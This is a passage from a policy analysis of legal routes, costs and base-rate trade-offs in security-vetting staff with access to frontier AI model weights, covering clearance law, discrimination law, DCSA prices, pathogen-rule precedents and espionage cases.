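2. Weights are instructions to a machine that nobody discusses number by number, so it probably does not protect them.
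3. Enforcing a ban on publishing AI research would be a prior restraint.
4. The government would therefore have to meet the Pentagon Papers standard, and nobody had yet shown that AI research could do damage on that scale.

The most useful part of Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, is its distinction between methods and weights. Controlling who could copy the test lab's weights would regulate access to a file, whereas classifying its training methods would stop people from explaining ideas to each other. The distinction is not secure, however, because it relies on an opinion that the issuing court withdrew. The institute's own page for the paper describes the analysis as "a starting point for future work" on a topic outside its team's expertise.

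The paper's fourth step has also weakened since September 2025, because Anthropic and OpenAI have confirmed that their unreleased models found weaknesses in the mathematics behind widely used cryptography. A working attack on a code that protects bank payments would be much closer to a bomb design than anything Mark and Scher could point to. A court might block publication of such an attack for a few months, but it would be less likely to let the government classify the whole field.

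The speech problem may arise less often than the paper suggests. AI labs already keep their best methods secret, and a researcher has no constitutional right to publish her employer's trade secrets. A prior restraint matters when someone wants to publish, such as a university group, an independent researcher or a lab with a policy of openness. If the test lab accepts the secrecy, its researchers could still object to losing access to their own work, but mostly on due process grounds.

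Officials can also ask a lab to stop publishing without issuing a formal order. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not use threats against private companies to suppress speech. A lab that stopped publishing after officials threatened to delay its next model could cite that ruling, but a lab that agreed to a request made without threats would struggle to do so. Few labs would want to sue an agency that reviews their products.

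### Discrimination and background-check law

Employment law restricts what a lab may do on its own, and a lab can be penalized for cooperating too much with the government. Under 8 U.S.C. § 1324b, most employers may not reject applicants or dismiss employees because of their citizenship status. The section protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents, but it does not protect people on work visas from this kind of discrimination.

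An employer may discriminate by citizenship when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. The test lab could therefore hire only citizens for the 20 jobs on a classified contract. But if it stopped hiring permanent residents for any job near the model weights because it expected a clearance rule next year, no rule would yet require this. A rejected applicant could complain to the Justice Department and might win the job and back pay.

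The section covers hiring and firing but not job assignments, so a lab might be able to move a permanent resident off sensitive work if it kept her employed. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act does cover job assignments. It forbids discrimination by national origin and protects visa holders. It excuses an employer that turns someone away for failing a security requirement, but only if a statute or executive order imposed the requirement.

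The Justice Department has pursued companies over similar checks. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the department found that the company had required unnecessary documents from permanent residents as part of its export-control procedures. The department also sued SpaceX that year, alleging that the company had told refugees and people with asylum that export law barred it from hiring them. It dropped the case in 2025.

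California adds rules on background checks through its Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, which applies when an employer pays an outside firm to investigate someone's character or way of life. The employer must describe the inquiry in writing, get the person's written permission and let them request a copy of the report. According to Just Security, Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can stop companies from checking for foreign influence. He argued that a counterintelligence assessment should not go to the candidate.

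Lyons is right that a report naming an informant should not go to a suspected spy. But a copy of the report is also how an honest applicant finds out that the investigator has confused her with someone else. In *Just Security*, Khawam and Schnabel suggest that Congress override only the procedural rules that get in the way, and only for defined sensitive AI jobs. A good version of this override would give applicants a summary and a right to reply instead of the full report, in keeping with *Parker* and *Jifry*.

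Under one proposal, the government would give the lab only a recommendation. An employee who lost her access might then have nobody to sue, because the lab could say it did not know the reasons and the agency could say it had only given advice.

### The routes ranked by legal risk

From legally safest to weakest, the main ways of vetting the test lab's staff are:

1. **Clearances the lab accepts through a contract or an invitation.** Explicit rules authorize them, the lab and each employee consent, and citizenship discrimination is lawful where the rules require it. They would cover only a few dozen people.
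2. **Conditions on a foreign investment or a telecoms licence.** Statutes back the review, and the company can walk away from the deal. The risk rises if officials demand checks on staff who have no connection with the deal.
3. **A new statute requiring background checks for the 90 people who can copy weights.** Congress would supply the authority that *Greene* demands, and controlling access to a file raises few speech problems. With reasons, an appeal and court review, it should survive a challenge. It is the safest way to vet everyone who most needs it, and it would also give the lab a defence to many discrimination claims.
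4. **A published export rule covering weights and a few countries.** Existing law probably allows it, though it would reach only some visa holders. A letter as broad as the one Anthropic received in June is much easier to attack.
5. **Voluntary name checks under the June memorandum.** The lab consents, but with no law requiring it to act on the results, it could face discrimination claims if it removed people.
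6. **A statute requiring clearances for everyone who can use designated models.** Congress could probably restrict the weights, but *Egan* might then shield mistakes and political refusals from review. Excluding the 240 non-citizens would invite lawsuits over due process, especially from permanent residents already doing the work.
7. **A statute classifying AI research.** It would have the authority of Congress but would face the Pentagon Papers standard whenever someone wanted to publish. A law limited to practical attacks on named encryption standards would have the best chance.
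8. **A presidential or agency order requiring clearances without a new statute.** *Greene* and *Youngstown* both count against an agency's order, and an explicit presidential order would still have to overcome *Youngstown*. If it covered research as well as weights, it would face the speech problem too. A demand for employees' names under the Defense Production Act would be easier to defend.

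## The cost to a lab, its staff and the government

The legally safest routes are also the cheapest, because they cover few people. A requirement that everyone near the model weights hold a clearance would cost far more, and very little of the cost would be official fees. For the test lab, the total has four parts:

**total cost = investigation fees + working time lost while waiting + secure premises and security staff + the cost of replacing or walling off people who cannot be cleared**

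Walling off means keeping an employee but moving her away from the restricted work.

### Prices, waits and pay

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) sells background investigations to other parts of the government at published prices. Since October 2026, it has charged the Pentagon $735 for a Secret investigation and the decision that follows, and $6,240 for Top Secret (DCSA 2025). Overseas enquiries add $990. At the Secret level, an extra interview to resolve a problem in the file adds $1,056, so a Secret investigation of a researcher with relatives abroad could cost $2,781 if it needs both. Continuous vetting costs $94.80 per person per year. According to NIH's *For Administrators*, prices rose by 10 per cent for fiscal 2026 as DCSA began moving towards recovering its full costs.

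The average contractor's employee now waits 197 days for a Secret clearance and 243 for Top Secret, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers. For Top Secret, the investigation takes 97 days and adjudication takes 126, so hiring more investigators would not fix the delay. ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to process a security clearance* (2025) showed waits of 140 to 168 days for Secret and 239 to 249 for Top Secret. Those figures are hard to compare with the new averages, which cover all cases, because the usual older method left out the slowest tenth.

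Official figures on clearance times deserve some suspicion. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, warned in *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) of significant problems with their reliability. For example, a government progress report quoted in Jones's *What a Cleared Hire Really Costs* put the average Top Secret investigation at 57 days in the first three months of 2026. The next edition, the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), gives 90 days for the same quarter, apparently using the same method.

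The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80 per cent of people being vetted can start work on a preliminary decision, before the final one, though only about half of agencies supplied data. From April to June 2026, the preliminary decision took an average of 11 days for moderate-risk jobs, which include those needing a Secret clearance, and 24 days for high-risk ones. Interim clearances also let contractors' staff start work before a final decision.

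The cost of each day an employee spends waiting for clearance depends on their pay. Anthropic's employee costs in one quarter averaged $107,000 per person per month, or about $1.28 million a year (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). The company had 5,300 employees, and $1.1 billion of the quarter's bill was stock (Yang, 2026, *Anthropic 人力成本曝光*). Without stock, the cost was about $450,000 per person per year. Base salaries in Anthropic's visa filings since the start of 2025 averaged about $264,000, although two reached $1.38 million (McMurray, *The highest paying AI jobs*).

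The cost of secure rooms is the least reliable input to the estimates for the test lab. These rooms need controlled doors, alarms and often soundproofing, and the government publishes no standard price. Builders' quotes range from a few hundred dollars to more than $1,000 per square foot. The estimates use $500 to $1,000 per square foot and 100 square feet per person.

| Input | Low case | High case | Basis |
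|---|---|---|---|
| Fee per citizen | $735 | $7,230 | Official prices; the high case is Top Secret plus overseas enquiries |
| Days kept from restricted work | 11 | 243 | Preliminary decision; full Top Secret wait |
| Annual staff cost | $450,000 | $1.28 million | Anthropic, without and with stock |
| Work lost while waiting | Half | Half | Assumption |
| Secure room per person | $50,000 | $100,000 | Assumption |
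| Each security employee | $200,000 | $500,000 | The range Ma gives for counterintelligence jobs; one per 50 staff, and at least three, is an assumption |
| Each excluded non-citizen | $45,000 | $1.07 million | Assumption, explained below |

The low estimate of the cost of excluding a non-citizen assumes that the lab keeps her away from classified work and loses a tenth of the value of her work for a year. The high estimate assumes that she leaves. The lab then loses half a year's work and pays a recruiter a third of her replacement's first-year pay, which Jones found to be the usual fee for executive searches.

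### Fifty people, 600 people or everyone

In the smallest case, the test lab cuts the number of people who can copy weights from 90 to 50, and only those 50 need a clearance. If the usual two fifths are non-citizens, the group has 30 citizens and 20 non-citizens. In the middle case, the whole sensitive group of 600 needs a clearance. In the largest, all 3,000 employees do. This case also assumes that two fifths are non-citizens, which is probably too high because sales and office staff are more likely to be citizens than researchers are.

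| First-year cost | 50 people | 600 people | 3,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens investigated | 30 | 360 | 1,800 |
| Non-citizens excluded | 20 | 240 | 1,200 |
| Investigation fees | $0.02–0.2 million | $0.3–2.6 million | $1.3–13 million |
| Time lost waiting | $0.2–13 million | $2.4–154 million | $12–769 million |
| Secure rooms and security staff | $3–7 million | $32–66 million | $162–330 million |
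| Replacing or walling off staff | $0.9–21 million | $11–257 million | $54 million–1.3 billion |
| **Total** | **$4–41 million** | **$46–479 million** | **$230 million–2.4 billion** |

Fees are about 0.5 per cent of the total at every size. In the high case, the fee for one citizen is $7,230 and the lost work is worth about $427,000, nearly 60 times as much. At Anthropic's rates, the lab would spend about $3.9 billion a year on staff, so the high-case totals are roughly 1, 12 and 62 per cent of that.

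The ranges are wide because they depend on a few choices officials would make. If existing staff could keep working during their investigations, as France allows when it creates a restricted zone, a lab of the middle size would save up to $154 million. If the law required only checks on people, without classifying the weights, the lab would not need the rooms.

The estimates omit three costs, each of which would raise the total. First, they leave out computing, although classified weights would have to run on approved machines in data centres whose technicians might need clearances too. Second, they treat waiting as a one-off cost. Yang reports that Anthropic's staff grew fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, so at a lab growing that fast, four out of five employees would have joined the queue in less than two years. Third, they value lost time at what the lab pays its researchers,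 though it presumably expects their work to be worth more than that. The cryptography pause reportedly set Anthropic back nearly two months, and the delay probably mattered more to the company than the wages.

### Who pays

Cleared defence contractors don't pay most of these bills. Jones explains that DCSA charges the government agency, not the contractor, for an employee's investigation. The contractor pays for its security office, locked rooms and the wages of employees waiting for clearance, but it can normally count reasonable security costs as overhead and recover part of them in the prices it charges the government.

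The test lab has no government customer to pass the costs on to. It could raise prices for its ordinary customers, but its foreign competitors would not have to raise theirs. If it took the small classified contract, it could recover some of the cost of the security officer and the room for the 20 engineers, but it could not reasonably charge the agency for guarding commercial weights unrelated to the contract.

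Published totals for contractors are old and rough. In the 2010s, ISOO, which oversees classification, estimated that industry spent between $1 billion and $1.5 billion a year protecting classified information. ISOO's *Supporting Statement B* describes how officials surveyed a sample of sites and took the top of the estimated range as a maximum for security labour. The total averages roughly $100,000 for each of about 13,000 cleared sites, but a few large defence companies account for much of it, and many sites hold no classified documents. Even the smallest version of the test lab's requirement, with three security staff and 50 secure seats, would cost many times that average.

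The government's direct costs would be small. Top Secret investigations for 1,800 citizens, the largest scope, would cost $11.2 million at DCSA's prices. That would add about 1 per cent to the $1.2 billion to $1.3 billion the agency spends each year on vetting people, according to *DCSA Industrial Security Spending Surged to $163 Million in FY2025*, a digest of a GAO report. Government-wide spending is less certain. Agencies reported $300 million for clearance investigations in fiscal 2023 and more than $983 million in 2024 (ClearanceJobs), an increase too large to reflect a real change in the work.

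One lab would also add little to the queue. DCSA had about 121,000 cases in hand in mid-2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council, although its supplementary figures give 152,000. The test lab's 360 citizens would add about 0.3 per cent. Overseeing the companies could be harder. DCSA's regional staff for industrial security grew only from 319 to 329 between 2021 and 2025, and inspectors who can check how paper documents are stored may not know how to check a training cluster. The agency aims to complete 90 per cent of reviews of companies and their foreign owners within 14 days of receiving the paperwork (DCSA), but actual times may differ.

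Automation might eventually cut the wait. In June a DCSA official told Defense One that the agency was using AI to make "little tiny decisions" and pass them to a human (DiMolfetta 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). If that worked for adjudication, the slowest stage, it would help the test lab more than any discount on fees.

### Losing the people who cannot be cleared

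Of the test lab's 600 staff in sensitive roles, 240 are non-citizens. Limited access authorizations would let only a handful of them keep jobs near the weights. Money may not repair this loss, because the lab cannot replace a leading researcher if the few other people with her skills are also non-citizens.

The evidence suggests this could happen often. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article in Just Security, cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. It also cites figures from MacroPolo, a think tank, showing that 38 per cent of authors at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier. According to the article, 72 per cent of China-educated AI researchers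 now work at American institutions.

These figures do not give the share of non-citizens at any lab, because many foreign-born researchers have become citizens and some foreign-educated ones were always American. There is little company data. Rahman's *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* reports 219 approvals for Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026 under the H-1B programme, the main visa for skilled workers. That equals about 4 per cent of its present staff, whereas 20 per cent of the test lab's sensitive group hold visas. Counting other visa types would raise Anthropic's figure, and research teams probably have a higher share of visa holders than the company as a whole. Even so, the test lab may have too many visa holders, which would make the high estimates too high.

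If only one lab had to comply with a clearance rule, its foreign researchers could move to a competitor, which would hurt the lab far more than the country. If every American lab had to comply, those researchers would have to leave the field, the country or the restricted part of the work. Just Security describes China as the main alternative and points to its recruitment programme, Qiming. A rule meant to keep knowledge from China could therefore send some of the people who hold it there. Any estimate of how many would go is a guess, since most China-educated researchers who stayed did so for reasons such as colleagues, computing power and family, which a clearance rule would not entirely remove.

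Visa holders have less choice than other staff. A worker on an H-1B visa who loses her job generally has 60 days to find another sponsor or leave, and Rahman reports that the government has proposed ending that grace period. If it ended, a worker who lost her job because she failed a clearance could have to leave the country at once. Anthropic has told investors that tighter immigration policy could make it harder to recruit and keep staff. *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also describes a $100,000 fee on some new H-1B petitions, which courts have blocked, and a further proposed fee of $103,265. If those fees took effect, foreign recruits would cost more just as a clearance rule made them less useful to the lab.

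Clearance would burden citizens too. They would have to fill in the long questionnaire, report foreign contacts for as long as they kept the job, and accept that an official could end their work on advanced models. Some would rather work elsewhere. The Performance Accountability Council acknowledges that vetting has led many qualified candidates to give up on government jobs, though it gives no number.

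### What happened to research on pathogens

The closest precedent is the set of pathogen rules that followed the 2001 anthrax letters. According to *Pathogen Security*, Arturo Casadevall and David Relman argued that the rules might hold back work on treatments and so leave the public more exposed to biological threats.

M. Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and colleagues tested this fear in a 2010 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002, traced their co-authorship, and compared the results with research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules did not cover. By most measures, the field grew. More people published more papers, new authors kept entering the field, and more institutions worked together.

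They found that authors left the field faster than in the *Klebsiella* comparison group, and that research became about two to five times as expensive, measured by papers per million dollars of federal grants. Collaboration with foreign scientists grew in Ebola research but shrank in anthrax studies that did not use live, virulent bacteria.

The two-to-five-fold figure probably overstates the effect of vetting. Federal money for biodefence rose sharply after the anthrax letters, and a field whose funding jumps tends to produce fewer papers per dollar whatever its security rules. Some of the new money went into buildings and vaccine development, which yield few papers. The rules covered locks, inventories and inspections as well as people. Agencies then added their own requirements, as *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* describes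 for the highest-security laboratories, and they could do the same with an AI statute.

Still, the study suggests that security rules could slow every experiment even if a lab kept its staff and published as much as ever. If the rules reduced the output of the test lab's 600 people by a tenth, the loss would be about $77 million a year at Anthropic's average staff cost, or 30 times the highest estimate for investigation fees. The four-part formula does not include this loss, and nobody has measured it for AI.

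Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 American university scientists of Chinese descent after the Justice Department's China Initiative, which prosecuted some researchers over undisclosed ties to China. About 61 per cent had thought about leaving the United States. This is weak evidence of how lab staff would respond to clearance requirements, because thinking about leaving is much easier than doing it, and the respondents were reacting to prosecutions, which are more frightening than a clearance questionnaire.

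There seems to be no study with a comparison group on how clearance delays affect hiring, only reports of queues. In September 2026, CISA, which runs the invitation programme, had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearances (DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). This suggests that even an agency that grants clearances can't speed them up for its own recruits, but the figure doesn't measure how many of them will take another job first.

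### One spy among 600

Any check misses some spies and flags some honest people. Because spies are rare, most of the people it flags are honest, even if the check is accurate.

Suppose one of the test lab's 600 sensitive staff is a spy. The check catches 80 per cent of spies and wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest staff. Then:

- expected spies flagged: 1 × 0.80 = 0.8
- expected honest people flagged: 599 × 0.02 ≈ 12

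About 13 people fail, and each has a roughly 6 per cent chance (0.8 ÷ 12.8) of being the spy. The spy also has a one-in-five chance of passing and being trusted more than before.

The result depends on how common spies are, and nobody knows whether the lab has one. If the chance is one in ten, the check flags, on average, 150 honest people for every spy it catches. Extending the same check to all 3,000 employees helps only if there are spies in the added group. Otherwise, it flags 60 honest people instead of 12 and catches no more spies.

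The best remedy is to check flagged people a second time. Interviewing all of them would cost less than $15,000 at DCSA's price of $1,139 for an in-depth interview. If the interviews cleared nine in ten of the honest people and one in ten of the spies, about 1.2 honest people and 0.7 spies would remain flagged on average, and each person still flagged would have a 38 per cent chance of being a spy. The second check needs to use different evidence, because an interviewer who starts from the same mistaken database entry may repeat the error.

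How flagged employees are treated matters more than the error rate. If the lab moved 12 honest people to other work for two weeks while officials reviewed their cases, it would lose perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of work. If it dismissed them, the cost could reach $13 million, and they might lose their profession because of someone else's mistake. Giving flagged employees the right to see the reasons and reply is therefore fair and also saves money.

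### Spies who held clearances

Nobody can say whether 80 per cent is realistic, because the government does not know how many of the people it rejected would have become spies, but the known cases are not encouraging.

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in 1994 and passed two polygraph tests during that time. Robert Hanssen began spying for the Soviet Union in 1979, three years after joining the FBI, so a check at hiring could not have caught him. He continued, with interruptions, until 2001. Ana Montes is the more worrying example for people who would rely on checks at hiring, because Cuban intelligence had already recruited her when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985. She became one of its leading analysts on Cuba before her arrest in 2001.

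Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman with a Top Secret clearance, posted classified documents to an online chat group in 2022 and 2023. He seems to have wanted to impress his friends, and no foreign state recruited him. Colleagues had seen him looking at intelligence he did not need and told him to stop, but they did not report him properly. A lab can learn more from this case than from Ames's, because it can act on what colleagues see without a government database.

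Katherine Herbig, who studied espionage for the Pentagon's personnel security research centre, counted 209 Americans involved in espionage and related crimes between 1947 and 2015. Most had clearances, but this would be true even if vetting worked well, because it is people with access to secrets who are in a position to sell them.

Her count also suggests that spying by cleared people is rare, at about three known cases a year. According to Jones, nearly 2.5 million people in the Defense Department's system have current access to classified information, which implies about one new case per 800,000 people per year. By that standard, one spy in 600 is very pessimistic. But the count leaves out spies who were never caught, and AI researchers attract more attention from foreign intelligence services than the average cleared clerk. GAO reports that foreign entities try thousands of times a year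 to obtain classified information and technology from companies that already have cleared staff.

These are all reasons to spend more on controls that work even if vetting fails, such as the two-person rule for copying weights.

### The routes compared

Applying the same prices and pay to each route gives a rough ranking by cost.

| Route | People affected | Checks: cost and payer | Main cost to the test lab |
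|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear access permit | 10 investigated | About $5,000; the lab | Waiting, for a project it chose |
| Invitation, no contract | 36 investigated | About $36,000; the government | Employees' time |
| Small classified contract | 23 investigated | $17,000–144,000; the government | Security office and rooms, partly recoverable |
| New background-check law, weights only | 90 checked | About $150,000; the law would decide | Up to $2 million if mistakes cost people their jobs |
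| New background-check law, whole sensitive group | 600 checked | About $400,000; the law would decide | Up to $13 million if mistakes cost people their jobs |
| Export-control letter | 120 need licences | No application fee | $5–13 million in lost work |
| Reported NSA cryptography rule | 18 cleared, 12 excluded | Up to $112,000; unclear | $0.7–21 million, before secure rooms |
| Clearance for the sensitive group | 360 cleared, 240 excluded | $0.3–2.6 million; the law would decide | $46–477 million |

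The figures for a background-check law are based on services already in DCSA's catalogue. Each of the 600 people would get a search of national agency records ($140), a screening for foreign risk ($74) and a search of public online information ($280). The 90 people who can copy weights would also get the $1,139 interview. DCSA sells these services only to government bodies, so the lab could not order them itself, and Congress would have to decide who paid. The foreign-risk screening partly addresses foreign ties, which the pathogen and port checks barely cover.

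The export-control row assumes a letter like the one that made Anthropic suspend two models in June. It also assumes a 62-day wait for each of the 120 licences, during which each person loses half their work.

Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that someone in the group is working for a foreign state and will steal the weights. If clearances for all 600 people, as in the last row, caught that person 80 per cent of the time, the requirement would break even if the theft did between about $570 million and $6 billion of damage. If the cheaper check on 90 people caught the thief only half the time, it would break even at about $40 million of damage.

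The one-in-ten chance is invented. Halving it would double both thresholds but leave the ratio between them unchanged. Someone who puts the damage from a stolen frontier model in the tens of billions, as many officials would, could justify either measure. Even then, the cheaper check comes first, and the question is whether the much more expensive one would add enough, perhaps by catching more spies, to justify the extra spending and shutting 240 people out of work they are already doing.
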